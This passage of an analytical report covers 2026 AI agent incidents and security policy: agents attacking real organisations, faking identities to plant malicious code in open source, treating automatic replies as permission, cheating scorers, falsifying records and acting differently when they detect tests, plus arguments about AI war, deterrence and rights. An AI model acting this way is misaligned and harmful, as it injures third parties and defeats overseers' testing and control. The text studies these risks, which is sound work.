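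A similar incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between 25 and 28 July. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried and failed to insert malicious code into an open-source project, creating false identities to get the code approved. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

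AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. AISI explained the behaviour as persistent pursuit of the assigned objective, according to IT Brief UK. Inventing people to win a stranger's trust still involves predicting how that stranger will react and acting on the prediction. An engineer may reasonably call this a fault, but the project's volunteers need the same defences against it as against a human fraudster.

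In a later simulation without internet access, GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks, which put malicious code into software other people use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra's cyber classifiers were off and it received a summary of earlier failed attempts. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks on simulated internet targets.

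Help Net Security adds that Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Astra could have been looking for an excuse or following a badly worded instruction.

The percentages depend on both willingness and skill, because a run counts only if the model attempts an attack and completes it. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. The results would be 6.3% and about 29%, and the difference would come entirely from skill. AISI found that Astra also carried out a range of other unsanctioned activities more often than Sol, which suggests that the models differed in willingness too, but the completion rates alone cannot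 show by how much.

The evidence is better for a general tendency to break the rules of a test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI counted any action that served the task's goal but was out of scope or explicitly forbidden, and Sol tried such actions in 12.6% of tests. CyberScoop points out that the agents in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were trying to solve a challenge that someone had set. None of these cases shows what the agents would do without such a challenge.

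OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that the launch announcement left out independent findings to the contrary, although OpenAI's more detailed system card included them. Both the description and the findings could be correct, because a model can behave better in most tests and worse in a particular one. In that case, "better aligned" describes an average over the tests OpenAI chose, and a volunteer programmer cannot use it to predict how Astra would behave in an open-source project.

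### Testing a system that recognizes the test

Intelligence analysts expect an opponent to hide some things, which they call denial, and lie about others, which they call deception. India used denial in 1998 when it hid its preparations for a nuclear test from American satellites, partly by working at night. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to deceive Germany into expecting the main landing at Calais instead of Normandy.

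An AI system would be practising a kind of denial if it left its real reasons out of its written reasoning, and deception if it deliberately failed a test of dangerous skills. In either case, knowing when people are watching would help the system, just as the Indian engineers had to know when satellites would pass overhead.

AI models increasingly mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that the awareness affects behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were being evaluated than when they did not.

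Later evidence suggests that hiding a test has become difficult. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an open-source agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research, despite AISI's precautions. In September, AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results for Astra.

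A short calculation shows how this distorts a measurement. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

If the next version recognizes 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 3.4%, even though the model would behave as badly as before in real use. Running more tests doesn't help, because they all have the same bias. A developer that saw only the two measured rates would conclude that the new version was twice as safe.

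The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A model that recognizes a simulation may attack freely because it infers that nobody can get hurt. Astra's 29.2% could therefore overstate or understate what it would do outside a simulation. The July incident shows that similar behaviour can occur on the real internet, but it mostly involved a different model, and AISI doesn't know how real the targets seemed to that model.

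A system can behave this way without plotting against its testers, because training may simply have rewarded cautious answers to questions that look like tests. The number misleads the developer either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is a habit, more realistic tests may be enough. If the system is hiding a goal, testers also have to keep their methods secret and look for evidence it doesn't know they have, as intelligence agencies do. AISI built its Astra test from information about earlier incidents, which makes the test more realistic but leaves open how to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

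### Goldstein's argument for war between AI and humanity

If AI systems did have goals that conflicted with human ones, they might still prefer a settlement to a war, as most rivals do. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, asks whether the usual reasons for peace would hold. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the bargaining model of war to AI systems with conflicting goals, the ability to reason about opponents, and roughly human-level power. He concludes that war is a serious danger even if both sides are rational, for four main reasons:

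1. Nobody can measure AI capabilities well enough to predict who would win.
2. AI systems are opaque, and they analyse information differently from people.
3. AI systems may become much more powerful suddenly, so neither side can trust a bargain to last.
4. The two sides lack the obvious stopping points, or focal points, that help human enemies limit a war.

Recent tests support the claim about measurement. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to the Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI thinks the model's full capabilities are probably greater than the test showed.

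But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake also made the test easier than AISI had intended, by giving the models a better starting position. The models' safeguards were off, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. So even AISI, which built the test, can't say precisely how a real company would have fared, and the outcome of a war between AI systems and humanity would be far harder to predict.

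Uncertainty leads to war only if the two sides also disagree about who would win. Goldstein adds that they may disagree because people may be overconfident, thinking of AI systems as obedient tools, and because both sides have reasons to bluff. The two sides could also analyse evidence differently and so fail to reach the same estimate.

The Hugging Face case gives mixed evidence about opacity. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning, which no intelligence service can do with an enemy commander. But the agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym and still drew a false conclusion about the scorer, which led them into an attack that could gain them nothing. Their mistake shows how a capable system can misjudge the people it is dealing with, although it wasn't a disagreement about who would win a war.

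Goldstein gives three reasons to expect sudden power shifts: AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI systems may improve themselves. At Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed. This looks like a sudden jump, but a test that counts only complete success makes improvement seem more abrupt than it is because it hides partial progress.

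Some bargains between people and AI systems would change the balance of power on which they were based. AI systems would become weaker at once if they accepted an off-switch, and stronger if people allowed them to improve themselves. These are also the issues people would most want to settle.

Focal points matter once fighting has begun. Goldstein takes the idea from Schelling, who observed that enemies can limit a war without an explicit agreement if they both recognize the same boundary, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein's illustration gives each side 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights a total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3 and leaves the opponent with nothing. If each side thinks the other will show restraint with probability x, restraint is better when

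0.4x > 0.3x + 0.1 × (1 − x), so x must exceed 50%.

A recognized boundary can raise x above that level. But many boundaries depend on symmetry, since each side spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and biological weapons wouldn't harm them. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, so even a limited attack on the machines would kill people.

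### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes remedies for each danger. To reduce uncertainty, he recommends better tests of military capabilities, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. To prevent sudden power shifts, he would limit how fast AI systems improve and stop them from improving other AI systems. To create focal points, he would separate civilian from military AI and might give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal for published "price lists", which might match each human city to a particular computing cluster.

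Better measurement is worth having even if Goldstein is wrong about war, and so are limits on self-improvement if their drawbacks aren't too great. Some of his other proposals work against one another. He suggests building AI systems with many different designs to make it hard for them to act together, but then nobody could promise peace on behalf of all of them. Giving AI systems a territory might help limit a war, but they could also use it as a base for fighting one.

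Goldstein thinks a loose alliance of AI systems could wage something like a civil war without a formal government. The July agents developed rules for dividing work and vetoing risky actions within days, which makes collective action easier to imagine. They also broke those rules and overwrote one another's work. An alliance like that might be able to start a conflict but unable to keep to a settlement.

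### Whether legal rights could make peace pay

Goldstein's last group of remedies would make peace more valuable. He and the law professor Peter Salib had developed this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). The law treats an AI system as property, so its owner can delete or retrain it however it behaves. A system with its own goals would therefore gain little by remaining peaceful. People who understood this would have reason to disable it first, and the system would have reason to act before they did.

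Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. The systems could then sell their work and use the proceeds for their own goals. They argue that a bare right not to be harmed would be less reliable because people would gain little by respecting it, whereas trade benefits both sides and so gives both a continuing reason to keep trading.

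Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 20 to either side, and peaceful trade is worth 3 a year. If each side thinks peace will survive from one year to the next with probability s, the expected value of trade is

3 ÷ (1 − s)

Trade is worth more than 20 if s is above 85%. At 90%, it is worth 30 and both sides prefer peace. At 80%, it is worth only 15 and both prefer to attack. Rights would therefore have to be secure as well as generous, because s is lower if a government might cancel them after the next election.

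The same calculation shows that the required s could rise as AI improves. If an attack becomes worth 40 to the AI system, s has to be above 92.5%. If people also have less to sell, so that trade is worth only 1 a year to the system, s has to be above 97.5%. Defenders of trade can reply that even someone who is better at every task benefits from buying other people's work, because nobody can do everything at once, but this reply is weaker for software. A system that can run another copy of itself may need very little human labour, and it might prefer to seize land and electricity instead of paying for them.

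Property rights could also cause the power shift that Goldstein fears, since a successful AI system could spend its income on computing power. Limits on what it may own would reduce this danger but make peace less attractive to the system. The proposal makes most sense for systems that have fairly stable goals and are strong enough to be dangerous but not strong enough to win easily. The 2026 incidents don't establish that any such system exists.

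### Problems with deterring software

An AI system much stronger than humanity would have little reason to bargain. Goldstein accepts this and compares such a case to people stepping on anthills. Suppose, in his model, that an AI system would win a war with probability 0.6 and that the war would destroy 20% of everything. Fighting is then worth 48% of the total to the system and 32% to humanity, which leaves 20% to bargain over. If the system would instead win with probability 0.999 and the war would destroy 0.1%, fighting is worth 99.8% to the system, and humanity could get at most about 0.2% by agreement.

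He replies that his theory covers a wide middle range of capability, in which both sides could hurt each other. Its usefulness therefore depends on how long AI systems stay in that range. Bargaining may be possible for years if they improve gradually, but that period may be very short if they improve suddenly, which is his own reason for expecting war.

Another objection is that developers shape the preferences that deterrence would have to act on. The United States had to take Soviet aims as given, but an AI company can retrain its model, and it seems odd to threaten a system that one could correct. Goldstein answers that correction is unreliable because models learn their goals indirectly from rewards. He therefore wants institutions that encourage cooperation whatever the goals turn out to be.

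That is a good reason to have a second line of defence, but deterrence may not work as one. Training might produce a system that is indifferent to its own survival or to anything that happens after its current task. People would have nothing to threaten such a system with. A new model may also have different preferences from the last, so a government could not rely on what it had learned about the old one.

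Punishment is also hard to define for software. Prison takes away years of a person's life, but deleting one copy of a program may not harm it if a thousand others keep running. During the Hugging Face incident, agents sometimes agreed to end their own runs because this would help the rest, so a threat against a single agent would have had little effect on them. An effective threat would have to target something all the copies value, such as access to computing power or the success of their shared task.

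In a sense the July agents did face a threat of punishment, because they believed the scorer would fail them for cheating. The threat didn't stop them from cheating, and they tried to fool the scorer instead. One would expect this, because an agent with an impossible task gets no credit whether it is honest or caught cheating, so it can only gain by trying to cheat.

A reward for honesty can make cheating the worse option. Suppose passing is worth 1, an agent thinks it can cheat undetected with probability 0.1, and it gets 0.2 for reporting that the task is impossible. Reporting is then better than cheating, which has an expected value of 0.1. This works even if the agent fears nothing, but the tester has to be able to tell honest reports from false ones, or agents will report that difficult tasks are impossible.

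Physical and technical limits require even less knowledge of a system's preferences. If an agent has no connection to the outside, it doesn't matter whether it wants to leave. Strategists would call these limits deterrence by denial if they persuaded the agent not to try, but they can work as containment even if it does try. AISI says isolation and monitoring may be necessary for models like Astra, but warns that both may become less reliable as models improve.

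### Attribution and RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

A government can respond to an AI system only if it knows that an AI system is responsible. RAND explored this problem in its Robot Insurgency exercises, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues reported in October 2025 in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. In four runs, participants played the senior officials on the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council. They had to advise the president on how to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

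The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else was behind the attack. Sharing technical information with Beijing would help the attacker if China were responsible, but refusing to share it would help a rogue system that was spreading through computers in both countries. Participants therefore put great weight on identifying the attacker quickly.

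Many of them also thought the United States could not deal with such an attack using its present capabilities. If a rogue agent was responsible and had already spread as widely as in the scenario, an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before the crisis.

RAND's exercises are useful as evidence of how informed people would reason under pressure, but four runs of an invented crisis can't show how likely one is. RAND's designers also decided how far the agents had spread. The participants' concern about attribution seems justified, since the July attack took time to trace even though OpenAI had the agents' records and a reason to cooperate. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after the attack, and OpenAI found on 20 July, according to its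 incident report, that its own agents were probably responsible. A foreign government might have neither the records nor a reason to cooperate, and some agents in the July incident had learned to falsify records.

After identifying the computers used in an attack, investigators would also have to find out who built the model, who was running it, and whether anyone had ordered the attack. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. Knowing whose agent it was did not establish whether anyone had intended the intrusion. A hostile government could exploit this uncertainty by ordering an attack and then blaming a runaway agent.

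Disconnecting infected machines, running hospitals on backup systems and revoking stolen passwords are sensible responses to a cyberattack whether the attacker is a state, a criminal or a malfunctioning program. Retaliating against a state makes sense only if it ordered the attack, and asking it to help shut down the AI agents makes sense only if it did not. A plan made in advance could let officials take the defensive measures within minutes and hold off on the others until they have evidence of who, if anyone, ordered the attack.

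## Threat inflation and the politics of calling AI a security threat

Officials who wait for evidence of who ordered an attack will face pressure from people who claim to know already. Those people may be right, or they may be engaging in threat inflation, which means describing a threat as larger or more urgent than the evidence supports. Judging whether a claim was inflated requires comparing it with the evidence available at the time, because an inflated claim can come true by luck and a careful estimate can turn out wrong.

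### Recognizing inflation without hindsight

Writing in 2004 about the American debate before the invasion of Iraq, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann proposed four signs of threat inflation. The first is a claim outside the range that disinterested experts find plausible. The second is a run of worst-case answers to unrelated questions, since honest errors should sometimes understate the threat. The third is a double standard, as when officials accept an alarming report from a doubtful source but demand proof of a reassuring one. The fourth is circular reasoning, such as citing a government's hostility as proof that it has weapons, and the weapons as proof that it is hostile.

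Intelligence agencies' own standards suggest two more tests. An estimate should have a range, and its author should be able to name evidence that would change it. "China will have superintelligence by 2028" fails both. Someone who gave China a 5–20% chance, and said that a shortage of advanced chips would lower it, would pass both but might still be wrong. The tests also apply to claims that play down a danger. A company that calls its model safe without saying what result would change that judgment fails the second test.

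Tom Johansmeyer suggests another sign of threat inflation in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute. He argues that words such as "could" and "may" show that writers are extrapolating because they have too little experience to go on. That is true, but conditional words are also the honest way to describe something that has not happened. American analysts made one of their worst errors about Iraq without using conditional words, when they stated that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons".

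### Four estimates and the facts

| Subject | Official or expert estimate | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | Up to 500 by 1961 or 1962 (estimate of August 1958) | About four ready in September 1961 |
| Soviet Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 (Team B, 1976) | 235 in 1984 |
| Iraqi chemical weapons agent | 100 to 500 tonnes (estimate of October 2002) | No stockpile |
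| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest (estimate of July 1949) | Tested on 29 August 1949 |

The missile gap began as an estimate of what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow decided on a large programme. American politicians, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 campaign, turned it into a claim about what the Soviet Union would have. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher figures than the Army and Navy. Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead.

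Team B was a panel of outside experts whom the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, invited to challenge his own analysts' view of Soviet forces. Its figure for Soviet bombers was about twice the number that Anne Hessing Cahn gives in her history of the episode. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet Union could detect American submarines by means other than sound, and suggested that the Soviets might therefore have deployed such a system in secret. If analysts treat a lack of evidence as a sign of a secret weapon, no finding can lower their estimate of the threat.

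The Iraq estimate gave a range that did not include zero. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found only munitions from before 1991. The State Department's intelligence bureau had disputed the claims about a nuclear programme. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the public version of the estimate had dropped many of the caveats in the classified one, so voters received a more inflated claim than the analysts had written.

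In 1949, by contrast, American analysts underestimated a threat. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb almost a year before the earliest date they had thought possible, and a CIA report three weeks after the test still gave the old dates. Underestimates also help explain some of the later exaggeration. Before Team B met, the CIA had for years understated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. In 1991 inspectors in Iraq discovered a nuclear programme far more advanced than Western agencies had believed, and analysts who remembered this were reluctant to underestimate Iraq again. These four cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show which error is more common, but they show that a government can't protect itself simply by correcting its last error.

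### Who gains from larger and smaller threats

People's interests can pull their claims about AI in either direction.

| Who | Possible gain from a larger threat | Possible gain from a smaller one |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Attention, investment, and rules that small competitors cannot afford | Fewer restrictions and no recalls |
| Defence contractors | Orders for new systems | Quicker approval of systems they already sell |
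| Security agencies | Budgets and legal powers | Less blame for failing to act |
| Advocacy groups | Donations and access to officials | Attention for groups that campaign on other harms |
| Governments that want to win a race | Support for spending against the rival | Fewer safety rules at home |

A government in an AI race benefits most by both exaggerating what its rival will do with AI and understating what AI might do by accident, because a threat from the rival justifies speed, while a risk of accidents would justify delay.

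Interests affect how much a warning is worth as evidence, but they don't make it false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Its developer, which profits from alarm, would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, the reader should put the chance of danger at

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = about 14%

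Suppose instead that the warning comes from an employee who will lose money by speaking, and who would speak 50% of the time if the model were dangerous but only 5% of the time if it were not. The same calculation gives an estimate of about 53%. The developer's warning is weak evidence, but it still raises the estimate a little, so a reader who lowered the estimate below 10% because the developer was biased would be making a mistake.

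*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, as writing that his colleagues' fear of human extinction was "not a marketing stunt". NDTV reported that month that he left before his shares in the company had vested. The sacrifice makes it more likely that he was sincere, but it is weaker evidence that he was right, because sincere people who work together can share a mistake.

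### How an issue becomes a security issue

Whereas threat inflation concerns the gap between a claim and the evidence, securitization theory concerns what the claim achieves. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Suppose a health minister tells parliament that a new virus threatens the nation's survival and asks for power to close the borders without a vote. The minister is the speaker, the virus is the existential threat, parliament is the audience and closing the borders is the emergency measure. The attempt to securitize the virus succeeds if parliament agrees and fails if it refuses.

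Securitization theory leaves open whether a threat is real. A speaker can securitize an inflated threat, as the US government did with Iraq, or fail to securitize a real one. Wæver warned that states may use securitization to expand their power without good reason.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025, *Revista de Estudios Sociales*) applies securitization theory to 25 American texts from officials, technical experts and the press. It distinguishes threat language, which names an adversary and supports exceptional measures such as secrecy, from risk language, which describes conditions that could lead to harm and supports precautions such as safety margins and regulation.

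Two official texts show the difference. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, 10.67% of the passages that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded concerned militarization and 3.34% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission referred to China 696 times, though a commission on national security could hardly avoid the subject. These counts measure the commission's emphasis, not whether its fears were reasonable or whether its readers accepted them.

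### A threat to the nation and a threat to humanity

A speaker also has to say who is in danger. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement presented humanity as the potential victim. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay instead described a free world led by the United States and in danger from China. Buzan and Wæver use the term "macrosecuritization" for the attempt to securitize a danger on a global scale.

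In a 2023 University of Toronto dissertation, Nathan Sears examined why such attempts usually fail. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarize his argument, great powers may reach agreement when the danger to humanity dominates the debate, but when national security dominates, rivalry leads each to put its own power ahead of everyone's survival. Sears considers this the main reason for past failures. Humanity also has no government that could order emergency measures, and it cannot define itself against a foreign enemy as a nation can.

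The 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control fits this account. American and Soviet leaders both understood what the bomb could do. But the United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first, and neither would accept a period of weakness for the common good.

A state's fear for its own safety can nonetheless protect people elsewhere. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that makes its AI developers block help with biological weapons, which also denies that help to terrorists in other countries. Self-interest can also start cooperation. They point out that states gave up biological weapons programmes for national reasons before they negotiated a treaty against them. The history is less encouraging than they suggest, because the 1972 treaty did not provide for inspections, which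 gave states an opportunity to cheat. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

The two kinds of fear conflict when a government names its rival as the danger. An American lead in military AI worsens the security dilemma, whereas an American safeguard against an AI-assisted epidemic does not harm China.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

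In June 2026 the US government used a national security power to take a commercial AI model away from its users. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected users, but had extra safeguards against misuse for hacking.

Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traces the crisis to a phone call on 11 June in which Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, reportedly told the White House about a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions said Jassy was answering a government request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which draws on Politico's reporting.

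Senior officials then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them that the problem was limited and specific. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, the officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. One official later called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

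Reuters and Bloomberg both saw Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, but their accounts of who posed the threat differ. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that Lutnick feared use of the models by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, although he cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a type of user without offering evidence that such users had tried to use the models.

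Another official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Anthropic understood the danger to be the "jailbreak", a method that a person of any nationality could use to bypass the safeguards.

These answers imply different measures. Better safeguards would address the jailbreak, and closer supervision would address a reckless company. A ban on foreign users addresses only those foreign spies who cannot borrow an American's account. If Anthropic had kept Fable running for Americans, the order would have left an American criminal with the same access as before.

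Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the size of the danger. The company had watched a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. If that is correct, the danger depends on what Fable added to an attacker's existing abilities, which in this demonstration was almost nothing. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter in support. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

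The government had interests too. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*. Nothing made public proves that this dispute led to the June order, but the dispute is a reason to ask for evidence. The government published none. Lutnick's restrictions applied "until further notice", with no stated conditions for lifting them. The public case was weak when judged by the signs of threat inflation, though officials may have had a better one that they could not disclose.

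Anthropic's earlier warnings about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, which it kept from wide release, may also have worked against it. Once officials had accepted that such a model was dangerous, Anthropic could not control their response, and they could use its warnings to justify a measure it opposed.

The measure was exceptional. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export lawyers questioned whether the law allowed it, because the regulations do not cover remote access to software and customers use these models remotely. The order of events fits securitization theory poorly, because the government did not need to persuade a public audience first. It acted within about a day under a 2018 statute, in which Congress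 had in effect agreed in advance to action in emergencies it could not foresee.

The episode ended in ordinary regulation. On 27 June the government let a group of organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls after what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) describes as a review of national security concerns. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, Anthropic promised new filters against harmful cyber requests, earlier government access to its models, and more information about jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If this scale had existed on 11 June, the two sides could have argued about where this jailbreak fell on it. But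 Anthropic might not have promised so much so quickly if its best models had still been on sale.

### Race language and calls to slow down

When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the review would "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). He had justified the restriction by pointing to foreign adversaries, then justified lifting it by the need to stay ahead. Both arguments appeal to protecting the nation, but they can support opposite policies towards the same model.

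In September the argument for staying ahead prevailed. After several of the laboratories' agents broke into outside organizations, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down. But Axios reported that by 14 September President Trump had rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one needed was a "strong and smart" president. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. He was rejecting binding limits but not every precaution, since that same day he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

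| Speaker in 2026 | Who or what was the threat | Who was in danger | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick, June | Foreign military intelligence services | The United States | Licences for foreign users |
| Unnamed official, June | Anthropic's "recklessness" | The United States | The same controls |
| Trump, September | Anything that slows American AI | American leadership | No binding guardrails |
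| Amodei, September | AI progress that outruns safeguards | Humanity | Evaluators and a slower pace |
| Coxon, September | AI, and the companies building it | Humanity | Resignation and public warning |

If Sears is right, speakers who say the nation is threatened will prevail over those who say humanity is, and the binding decisions of 2026 so far fit that prediction. The US government imposed the June order by law, whereas Amodei's proposals depend on companies agreeing to them. But the laboratories also have commercial reasons to want coordination. A company that slows down alone loses customers, while a general slowdown would let the leading companies keep their lead. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta trailed the leaders, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Neither side's commercial interest shows whether a slower pace would be safer.

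### The critics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather manage risks than identify threats. They argue that threat language sustains a sense of crisis, takes money from other priorities and makes international agreement harder. Many useful rules don't need threat language, since aviation and drug companies already have to report test results to regulators. They admit that risk language can make insecurity feel permanent. They also accept that national securitization may be a practical first step, because one state can act sooner than a group of states can agree.

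Their preference works best for dangers without an enemy, such as a badly trained model. It works less well when someone is trying to steal a model or use it to attack a hospital, because an attacker adapts, like the saboteurs at the dam. The Fable episode suggests that governments can move between routine and emergency powers, but may use emergency powers first when routine ones are missing.

Johansmeyer argues that governments securitize too early. In 1993 two RAND analysts declared that "cyberwar is coming", and fear of it grew for decades even though, in his view, cyber weapons have achieved little in wars such as Russia's against Ukraine. He thinks AI is following the same course, and that exaggerated fear draws attention away from real problems and could cause escalation, especially if governments turn to deterrence. He also expects defenders to gain from AI. His history is a useful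 warning against assuming that every new technology will transform war. But the absence of a decisive cyberwar doesn't show that cyberattacks are minor, since criminals have used them to shut down hospitals and fuel pipelines.

James Lewis of CSIS traces the habit of predicting catastrophe to nuclear war, which gave popular culture its model of technology destroying the world, and to a loss of confidence after events such as the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that frightening stories then drew attention online, and companies learned to use them. He fears this will lead to rules that hold back growth and hurt poorer people most. His account plausibly explains why false alarms spread, but true alarms would spread for the same reasons. He also mocks a pundit who predicted a pandemic with tens of millions of deaths, and says that Covid-19 killed 7 million. The prediction was closer than this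 suggests, because 7 million is roughly the number of officially reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a more systematic criticism, based on a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points, and frequent descriptions of AI in human terms. Few of the papers discussed who owns the infrastructure that an uncontrolled system would need. These are real weaknesses in that literature, but they do not show that the risk is small. The researchers searched for papers in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and left out the technical reports in which developers and testing organizations publish much of their evidence.

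Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that threat claims have made AI less safe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed methods of risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year. Engineers then had to show that a particular system met the limit in a particular use.

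They argue that AI developers have taken over both jobs, deciding for themselves what risk is acceptable and testing a model's general abilities instead of its reliability in a given task. Talk of a race with China makes this seem necessary. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The armed forces may then adopt unreliable systems that an enemy can exploit, so the fear of falling behind China could leave the United States weaker against it. This objection to race language is serious because it accepts national security as the goal and does not depend on any assumption about superintelligence.

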